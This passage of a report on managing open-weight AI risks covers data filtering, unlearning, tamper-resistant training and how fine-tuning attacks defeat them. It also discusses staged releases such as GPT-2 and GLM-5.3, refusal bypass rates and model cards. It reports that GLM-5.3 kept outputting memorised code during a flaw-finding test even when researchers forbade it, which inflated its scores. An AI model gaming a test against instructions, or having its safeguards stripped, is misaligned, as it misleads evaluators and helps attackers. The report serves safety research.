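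Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to answer a question about virology, but needs no rare knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Results also depend on how well a developer does the filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective.

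### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of separating a skill

Moonshot AI tried something similar on a much more capable model, removing cyberattack material from the training data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

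The reduction was small compared with the improvement from one model to the next. The score rose by 48 points without the cyberattack material, about 83 percent of the 57.5 points it would have risen with it. Most of the new hacking ability therefore seems to have come from training on other things.

That is plausible, because hacking uses many skills that developers want a model to have, including reading code, noticing mistakes, using software tools and keeping going through a long task. Any training that fixes general weaknesses, such as the poor time management that limited gpt-oss, should also make a model better at hacking.

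Biology may be different. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular experimental results, such as which conditions and reagents worked, and that a model learns these from particular documents. If so, a developer could leave those documents out of the training data without harming ordinary use. The company calls this an open research question, since a model that reasons well enough might rediscover what the filter removed. It also concedes that dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may overlap too much for a filter to separate them cleanly.

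The Kimi figures don't measure the limits of filtering very well. A score of 90.5 percent is close to the maximum, so the unreduced model may have been better than the test could show, and Moonshot may have removed more ability than the scores suggest. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the launch announcement that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot began filtering only after the base model had learned whatever Kimi K3's original training data contained about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning.

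Even the reduced model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The 81 percent figure is also for the model as Moonshot published it, and an attacker could fine-tune it on hacking tasks. These tasks are probably easier to collect than secret biological information, because people have published many practice challenges for security students.

Removing hacking skills from a model also hurts defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because its questions kept triggering the security filters of closed ones. A model that had never learned about attacks would have been less useful. Developers can't easily remove only the offensive knowledge, since attack and defence both involve finding the same flaws.

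### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer can't filter a trained model's data without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by training the existing model further. The developer prepares a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of text on everything the model should still know. The further training pushes the model's internal representation of the forget set toward random noise while keeping its processing of the retain set the same. If this works, the model answers questions on the dangerous subject no better than chance.

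In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model to recover the forbidden ability, measures how much comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack will recover less. By repeating this many times, the developer hopes to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used this approach in a method called TAR and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. In some tests, the safeguards appeared to withstand 5,000 steps.

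Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked these claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by testing TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's representations of harmful questions toward noise. They used the inventors' published models and mostly kept to attacks that the inventors said their defences could resist.

Qi and colleagues first shuffled the attacker's training examples. The original code had presented them in the same order every time, so each attack always gave the same result. They then ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. TAR's inventors had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on the biology exam to about 45 percent. In the new runs, the best attempt with each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the model's score before TAR. At two of the settings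 RepNoise's inventors had used, the worst of five runs also left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

Using standard fine-tuning software instead of the inventors' own made the attacks more reliable, as did slightly different training settings. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which gives little protection against an attacker who knows how to keep training stable.

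One version of TAR failed even without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25 percent on the exam in the usual format, as though the knowledge had been removed. But it scored above 45 percent when the researchers asked the same questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but was overly cautious about harmless biology and did worse on a range of ordinary tasks.

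Qi and colleagues also tested whether the models had lost the knowledge. If a model has lost information, training it on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back. But fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's ability to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set largely restored its score on the exam. The models had apparently kept the information and lost only the ability to use it in the usual way. Tse and colleagues likewise describe unlearning as obscuring knowledge instead of removing it, and cite attacks that needed as few as ten unrelated examples. The models in *Deep Ignorance* did pass this test, which is the best evidence that filtering does something that unlearning doesn't.

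Averaging the results caused part of the overstatement. The TAR paper reported the mean score across 28 attacks as its main result, although 20 of them used the same method with different settings. An attacker needs only one that works. Suppose that 27 attacks leave a model scoring 25 percent and one raises its score to 65. The mean is about 26 percent, so the defence looks nearly perfect, but anyone who finds the successful attack can recover the knowledge.

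These findings apply to two methods on models with seven or eight billion parameters, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder. They recommend that developers say exactly which attacks a defence is meant to stop. They compare this to the rating of safes, where a TL-15 label certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

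### What remains unsolved

Broader tests have since produced similar results. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review cited a recent preprint's finding that no current approach withstands all tampering attacks. *TamperBench* (2026), the University of Waterloo's shared set of tests, applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences. The university reported in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) that the researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21. The most damaging attack usually combined fine-tuning with prompts written to get around refusals.

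*TamperBench* found that defences added after the main training were largely unsuccessful. This is little evidence about data filtering, which happens earlier. The paper also found no simple rule for choosing a safer model. Whether safety training made a model more or less resistant to tampering than its base version depended on the model family, with Llama 3 and Qwen3 showing opposite results.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. The survey suggests applying tamper-resistant methods for much longer, or during the main training, and simulating a wider variety of attackers.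 It adds that methods applied after the main training may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge thoroughly.

Researchers have mostly tested whether defences survive fine-tuning, but people can also modify a model by merging it with another, compressing it or deleting some of its weights, and many do so for ordinary reasons. A defence that survives fine-tuning might still fail when a hobbyist compresses the model to fit on a home computer, and the hobbyist might not notice.

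Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures so that attackers get wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by adding biology papers rewritten to contain false information to the training data. This method gave no clear advantage over filtering and often raised the model's score on the exam. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it guess.

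Filtering has its own unsolved problems. Most detailed research has been on English text, but a filter for a leading model would also have to work on other languages and on images. A larger model may learn a fact from fewer documents, so its filter may have to let fewer through. Researchers can't yet predict when a model will infer a dangerous fact from many harmless ones. Tse and colleagues say no one has yet shown that methods for embedding safety more deeply in a model work at the scale of frontier models.

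Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make the attack difficult. It may be getting easier. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can get another AI model to do the engineering. That model could help write the code and choose the settings, which a novice would once have found difficult, but the attacker would still need the missing data and the chips to train on it. Two chips were enough for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, but for one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the hardware alone would exclude most individuals, though not a well-funded group.

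## Releasing a model in stages

People can remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded its weights, so a developer has the most control before publishing the weights. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and uses each step to gather evidence or prepare defences. The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released over nine months in 2019. In August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in a similar way over 11 days. The model is good enough at hacking that at least five outside groups have since tested it.

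### What a stage is for

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can see how people use it and learn things its own tests missed. Selected defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. If something goes wrong, the developer can close accounts, tighten the filters or withdraw the model.

Releasing a model's weights differs from all the earlier steps because the developer can't undo it. Expanding API access from 100 customers to a million may reach more people than publishing weights that few can afford to run, but the developer could reverse that expansion within a day. Releasing the weights therefore requires stronger evidence than the earlier steps.

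A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that publishing the weights would do serious harm, H the size of that harm, B the benefit of publishing, and c the cost of waiting. Let d be the probability that, if the model is dangerous, the stage reveals this and the developer then keeps the weights private. Compared with publishing at once:

value of the stage = p × d × (H − B) − c

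Suppose p is 10 percent, H is 100, B is 20 and c is 1. A stage with a 60 percent chance of catching the danger (d) is worth 3.8. A stage with a 10 percent chance is worth −0.2, slightly worse than publishing immediately. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores false alarms and any defences people build during the wait. The value of d depends on both the quality of the developer's tests and its willingness to stop. If the developer will publish the model regardless of what it finds, d is zero, and waiting can help only by giving other people time to prepare.

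### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February 2019 it described all four but published only the smallest, because it feared people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. The essay *Staged release* quotes the later steps from OpenAI's final report.

| 2019 | Parameters of the released model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
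| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | First version of OpenAI's report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

Four outside institutions studied the larger models during this time. Cornell University measured how convincing people found the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the models. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon on bias. Irene Solaiman, who later proposed the six levels of access, was lead author of OpenAI's report on the results.

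In the Cornell survey, people gave the text of the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The 774-million model scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the second increase was less than a third of the first. Releasing a model in increasing sizes can provide this kind of evidence because a developer can compare the next model with one that people already have.

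The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies and concluded that extremist groups could use it to produce propaganda. OpenAI found people discussing possible misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest model about 95 percent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. If it also classified 95 percent of human texts correctly, and 100 of 10,000 news articles came from the model, the detector would flag 95 of the model's articles and 495 articles by people. About five in six of the flagged articles would therefore be written by people.

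Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that other researchers couldn't check its claims without the model. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model. The computing would have cost about $50,000. They argued that others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect generated text. OpenAI published its own version less than three months later.

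The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether the delay was warranted. The model may never have been very dangerous, or people may have used the delay well. OpenAI also couldn't see what most users did with their copies. GPT-2's staged release is better evidence that staging can produce research than that it can prevent harm.

*Staged release* points out that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2. Each stage of GPT-2's release was a stronger model that anyone could download. Developers now more often give one model to a growing number of people, or begin without features such as fine-tuning. The essay is sceptical about doing this for closed models, arguing that most releases improve only slightly on earlier ones and that staging would be unnecessary if a developer tested its models well and monitored their use. It also expresses doubt that any developer yet did both. The argument is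 less persuasive for open weights, because the developer can't monitor them after release. A reader made a similar point in reply, treating the public release of weights as a separate issue.

### Access for defenders, researchers and the public

Thinking Machines proposes stages that differ in who gets access and in what they can do with the model.

| Access | Who gets it | What it should produce |
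|---|---|---|
| Early use through an API | Selected defenders | Repairs to weak systems, and warning of likely misuse |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Specialised tools that detect or block attacks |
| Access to the weights and internal workings | Vetted safety researchers | Knowledge of how the model fails |
| Monitored use through an API | The public | Evidence of how people misuse it |
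| Open weights | Anyone | Free use, study and modification |

In hosted fine-tuning, users supply their own training data and control how the training runs, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, which they couldn't have done through a chat window. Hosted fine-tuning also allows worse misuse than an ordinary API, because a customer can train the model for a harmful task, but the provider can watch for this and cut the customer off.

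Thinking Machines says hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness. It sells such a service, Tinker, and so has a commercial reason to hold this view. The claim is plausible for a company that mainly wants to customise a model, but less so for a hospital that can't send records to an outside server or a scientist who needs a copy that will never change.

These stages need not end with open weights. Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage and, when defences improve, reconsidering a model it has held back. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because what defenders learn from a model becomes outdated as newer models arrive.

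### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework in November 2026, three months after the release of GLM-5.3. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model calls for restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or an API while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a published model later turns out to be red, only others, such as defenders and hosting platforms, can reduce the damage.

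Developers are supposed to consider four dimensions together when deciding whether a model crosses a threshold:

- **Enabling capability** is what a well-resourced person could get the model to do after fine-tuning it.
- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model, under what rules, and with what oversight.
- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever might cause harm, from criminals to engineers who install the model badly.
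- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. For example, it is higher if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The dimensions have no units, so this comparison can't be calculated. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. A hacking model could be rated yellow this year and green the next if enough organisations fixed their software in between.

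Tse and colleagues say the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. This is difficult to apply to downloadable models because published weights reach every society at once, so a developer can't release them only where defences are good. A cautious developer would have to judge resilience by the least prepared places where an attack could do serious damage.

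A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is broadly acceptable for modified copies too, including copies that no longer refuse anything. A developer therefore can't move a model from yellow to green just by training it to refuse more often. Either tests have to show that the model is less dangerous than it seemed, even without its refusals, or defences have to improve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

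The best-known recent staged release involved a closed model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, for defensive use only. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

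Anthropic could have ended any participant's access, but it could not control when someone else would build a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that such models existed, and gave GLM-5.3 as their example.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, made by training GLM-5.2 further, on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that this training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model improved most at turning flaws into working attacks, and the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.AI had not intended these gains.

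| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws in source code) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (progress from a flaw to an attack) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, longer time limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

*Scores from Z.AI's model card.*

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The ExploitGym comparison is the least certain, because noze, an Italian technology company, points out in its article *GLM-5.3* that Z.AI did not list the two American models among those it tested itself.

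Z.AI said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls. KrASIA reports that the most sensitive cybersecurity functions were at first open only to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. Other customers could apparently use the model well before the weights were released, since the newsletter article lists subscriptions and an API as available while the weights were still to come. Tse and colleagues, who include three people from Z.AI, describe a stricter order, with vetted partners first, then wider access and the API, and finally the weights. Both accounts could be right if the partners started before the public announcement.

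The partners included Tsinghua University, Nankai University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that they and Z.AI found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. The article describes more than 1,000 of the vulnerabilities as medium-to-high risk, while Axios describes them as critical and high.

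Z.AI presented the release as good for defenders. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", and offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

That limited what Z.AI could achieve by strengthening its controls. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections, of which only one, training the model to reject malicious tasks, is built into the weights. The other two are systems that screen risky requests and systems that monitor the model's work.

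According to noze, Z.AI published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and about three days earlier than promised. People had downloaded them 94,403 times by 2 September. Z.AI's only remaining control was through the licence, which requires a company with revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months to pass a security review by Z.AI before selling access to the model. This covers the largest cloud companies, but not smaller inference providers or anyone running the model privately.

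The delay may not have covered the smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as already released when the larger model's were still due. The public had also been using Flash on OpenRouter and other services under the name Ox Alpha, without being told who made it. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the full model.

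Flash may also be capable of cyberattacks. An article on the French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40. The article is an AI-written summary of another outlet's report, so it is weak evidence for the figure. If the article is right, Z.AI delayed one dangerous model while Flash, which is also dangerous and cheaper, was already available.

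### What outside testers found

Outside testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model's ability to develop attack code and published a detailed report on 30 October. Its main result, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), was that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor. This matches Z.AI's own scores on ExploitBench, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports the same conclusion.

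The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once. It moved from one compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the target data.

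AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) confirms that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Three in 13 is still a low success rate, and "at least once" does not show how often the model failed at those three. An attacker who can retry easily may not mind failing often, but one who has to avoid detection would.

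Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, memorised code contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original file can compare it with the altered one, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. The model repeatedly output memorised code even when the researchers forbade it.

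The same problem could affect CyberGym, since that test uses known vulnerabilities. To prevent cheating, Z.AI blocked access to most of the internet and deleted the projects' Git data, which can include their change history, but it couldn't delete what the model had memorised. This makes the 84.5 percent a poor measure of how well GLM-5.3 finds unknown flaws. It doesn't necessarily make the model's rank too high, because Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for GLM-5.3's success in Irregular's network scenarios.

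Anthropic focused on safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. In Irregular's tests of the officially released weights, the model refused none of the 13 scenarios.

The comparison favours Anthropic's own closed models, which compete with GLM-5.3. It also partly compares different things, because much of a closed model's protection is outside its weights. Still, Anthropic's main findings fit the other evidence. Irregular's result supports the finding on safeguards, and three other groups found large gains in capability. The weak refusals don't seem to be unique to Z.AI. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying to develop exploits.

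### The dispute over cyber-capable weights

GLM-5.3 revived the argument that had followed GPT-2, but GLM-5.3 has much clearer uses for an attacker. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that early tests suggested the alarm might be exaggerated, since Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. That view was reasonable in August, but it is much less so now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

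People who want such weights held back can point out that exploiting a flaw is much quicker than repairing it everywhere. An attacker needs only one machine that still runs the old software, and some organisations take months or years to update. The attacker can also work unobserved. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a privately run AI agent could help with many of its tasks. A criminal might then only need to check occasionally on a team of hacking agents during a break-in.

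Those who favour withholding the weights can also argue that defenders don't need them to benefit from a model. The participants in Project Glasswing found thousands of vulnerabilities with a model they couldn't download. A developer could offer the same access to many more defenders and still cut off anyone who misused it.

Nvidia, the Open Secure AI Alliance and others say that defenders need cyber-capable weights. The opposing plan, to give access only to vetted defenders, is weak because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank will probably get access, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not, and neither may a government on poor terms with the developer's country. Closed models also refuse requests from legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its systems. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt an open-weight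 model and run it on their own machines, so they don't depend on a few companies during an emergency.

Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that anyone will eventually be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and recommends that governments concentrate on making systems harder to attack.

Companies on both sides have commercial interests, so their arguments should be judged on their merits. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, Z.AI competes with them by publishing weights, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run those weights.

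Lawfare's argument is strong against withholding weights permanently. AISI found in July that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so another developer would probably publish something similar before long. The argument is much weaker against a delay of a few months, because defenders can use that time. Defenders' needs justify giving many more of them access, but that doesn't always require anonymous downloads, which matter most to people who can't pass the vetting or can't send their data to someone else's server. We don't know how many important defenders are in that position, or how quickly the slowest important organisations would install fixes. Better evidence on either could reasonably change someone's mind about how long the delay should be.

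### What two weeks could achieve

A developer can do some useful work in eleven days. Anthropic and Mozilla found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks with an older model. A developer could also use the eleven days to remove the refusals from a copy of its model, test what the copy can do, and warn the makers of vulnerable software.

The roughly 11 days between Z.AI's announcement and the release of the weights are too little time for most repairs. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. If Z.AI had reported all 2,436 vulnerabilities on the day of the announcement, the maintainers would have had to fix about 220 a day to finish before the weights came out. Each of the 269 projects would have had about nine to fix on average, which a large company could manage more easily than a volunteer. Users would then still have had to install the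 updates.

Most of the time defenders had to prepare came before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57 percent on ExploitBench, and Z.AI reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. The test set-ups may have differed, but the scores suggest that the two models were roughly comparable at building exploits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 140 days before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, and for the first 129 of those days Z.AI hadn't yet finished or announced its model. Only Anthropic's selected partners could use Mythos Preview during that period, and many other defenders therefore got little direct benefit from it.

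Tests by Irregular and Anthropic suggest that the delay also left little protection in the weights. CAISI published its assessment 23 days after the weights were released, and Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute published theirs later, so none of this published evidence could have influenced the decision to release. Z.AI's partners did test the model beforehand, but the model card gives neither the results of the safety review nor the findings that would have made Z.AI keep the weights private. It is therefore hard to tell whether the company could have stopped the release, or whether d in the earlier formula was close to zero.

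The delay may still have been valuable as a precedent, because a company that has once accepted safety as a reason to delay open weights may find that reason harder to ignore with a more dangerous model. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Concordia AI later wrote its framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a disinterested observer.

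### What evidence should open the next stage

Thinking Machines has left this question open, but GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 suggest some requirements for the step to open weights.

The developer needs results from worst-case fine-tuning and a comparison with the strongest models that people can already download. For cyber capabilities, the tests should include code that the model can't have seen in training. Otherwise the developer may mistake memorized answers for skill, or miss that a model is weak at familiar puzzles but good at carrying out complete attacks.

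Evidence about defences should measure how many vulnerabilities have been fixed. Z.AI published the number of vulnerabilities it had found, which shows that the model is useful to defenders. The share of serious vulnerabilities that users had patched by 25 August would have been a better guide to whether the world was ready. A developer could set a minimum share in advance, perhaps a higher one for software that hospitals and power companies use.

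Records of misuse from a monitored API are also useful, but they are better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If customers often misuse the model despite being watched, the developer has good reason to delay the open release. If they rarely do, the most serious attackers may be avoiding the API, especially when the developer has announced that a copy nobody can monitor will be available in two weeks.

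Outside evaluators should finish their tests before the final release decision and be free to publish the results. The developer should also write down beforehand which results would stop the release, so that it can't reinterpret a bad result under commercial pressure. These rules would have to allow for other companies' releases, because holding back the weights protects much less if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model during the wait.

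A fixed release date makes staged release harder, because customers and investors come to expect the weights on that day. Without a date, a developer could call a model "staged" and never release the weights. The developer could instead announce when it will review the evidence, and decide only then whether to publish them.

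## Model cards, transparency reports and licences

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still tell people what it knows about the model in a model card, sometimes with longer reports, and set terms for using the model in a licence. These documents are separate from the weights, and the model runs just as well without them. They make a difference only if developers write them carefully, people who modify the model pass them on, and users, platforms or courts take notice of them.

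### What a model card can tell a user

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when Mitchell worked at Google. Each card would state what a model is for, what data the developer used to train and test it, how well it performs, and what its limits and ethical risks are. It would also give separate test results for different groups of people.

Hugging Face later built model cards into its site. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes each card as a text file with a block of machine-readable labels at the top. The labels can include the model's licence, its training datasets and the model it was built from. The standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave them out.

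Suppose a clinic wants a model to summarise patient letters in Swahili. The clinic can learn from a good model card whether its computers can run the model, whether the licence allows this use, and whether the developer tested the model in Swahili. This information is often enough to rule a model out, but not to approve it. The developer didn't test the model on the clinic's letters, and the card describes the original model, while the clinic will probably run a compressed copy. The clinic also has to trust the developer, who wrote the card and chose which results to include.

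### A full account and a sparse one

Model documentation can vary widely. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model for text and other media, came out in October 2026 with unusually complete records, while Thinking Machines released Inkling that July with a short model card.

| | Apertus 1.5 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | All public, each named with its version | One named, the rest described by type |
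| Data the developer made itself | Published under open licences | Described in general terms |
| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Separate use policy | Yes, and users accept it before downloading | Yes, and downloading counts as accepting it |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the hardware needed for each version of the weights and gives the model's scores on 24 tests alongside those of up to eight other models. These practical details could help a developer make a shortlist of open-weight models.

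The Inkling model card is much weaker on social effects. It lists the model's languages as "English, general multilingual support", and its only multilingual result is one overall exam score of 88.7 percent. Thinking Machines says it tested for flattery, manipulation and emotional dependence but gives no results. Three of the card's 24 scores concern refusals, and none measures bias. The card warns that Inkling may reflect biases in its training data and may work unevenly across languages, which is true of almost any language model. Chae and colleagues criticise many cards for giving such warnings without the test, the observed failure or the conditions that would let a reader act on them. The company sensibly advises users to evaluate the model's fairness for their own language and population, but the card gives them little information to start from.

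Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Its section on training data is only a few sentences long, and a linked statement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, describes the company's general practices rather than any particular model.

The company also filled in the EU's standard form on training data. In *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), it names one large dataset, Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The form has a field for the most relevant domain names, but the company lists kinds of website (academic, scientific, code-related and so on) without naming any sites. It describes the AI models that generated synthetic training data as "internal models and third party models". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports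 that one of these models was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Inkling's card mentions Kimi K2.5 only as a competitor in the table of scores.

The omission matters because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's habits. Someone who notices that Inkling avoids a political subject can't tell from the card whether Thinking Machines chose that behaviour or it came from Kimi. Chae and colleagues call this the hidden heritage problem, and they want cards to put a model's ancestry ahead of its benchmark scores.

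With Apertus, outsiders can investigate such questions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that every dataset is public and that the team also published the examples it used to fine-tune the model to follow instructions. A researcher who suspects that the model memorised a private document can search the data for it, and one studying bias can trace a stereotype back to the data. This takes time and skill that the Swahili clinic doesn't have, but the clinic can benefit if somebody else does it.

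### How complete documentation usually is

Inkling's card is closer to normal practice than Apertus's records are. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for safety-related words and checked for licences and use policies. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences in the AI supply chain, cites a figure for training data across all of Hugging Face.

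| What the documentation includes | Share of models | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% | 500 most downloaded |
| A licence | 85.0% | 500 most downloaded |
| Safety information | 75.2% | 500 most downloaded |
| Any mention of harmful bias or homogenisation | 36.6% | 500 most downloaded |
| A use policy | 21.2% | 500 most downloaded |
| Training datasets, listed in the card's labels | 7.1% | Hugging Face generally |

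The safety and bias figures overstate how many cards discuss these topics, because a single relevant word can be enough for a card to count. The training data figure probably understates disclosure, since some developers describe their data in the text but leave the label empty. Licences may also be less common outside the top 500. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang et al., 2026) found no declared licence for more than a third of the AI artifacts it studied.

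Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the amount of safety documentation. The amount varied by developer. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

Derivative models tend to have worse model cards than the models they come from. According to AcaWiki's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a summary of a study of about 1.86 million Hugging Face models, cards become shorter and more standardised with each generation, with more text from templates. People who modify a model may not know what its developer left out of the card, so they may be unable to add it.

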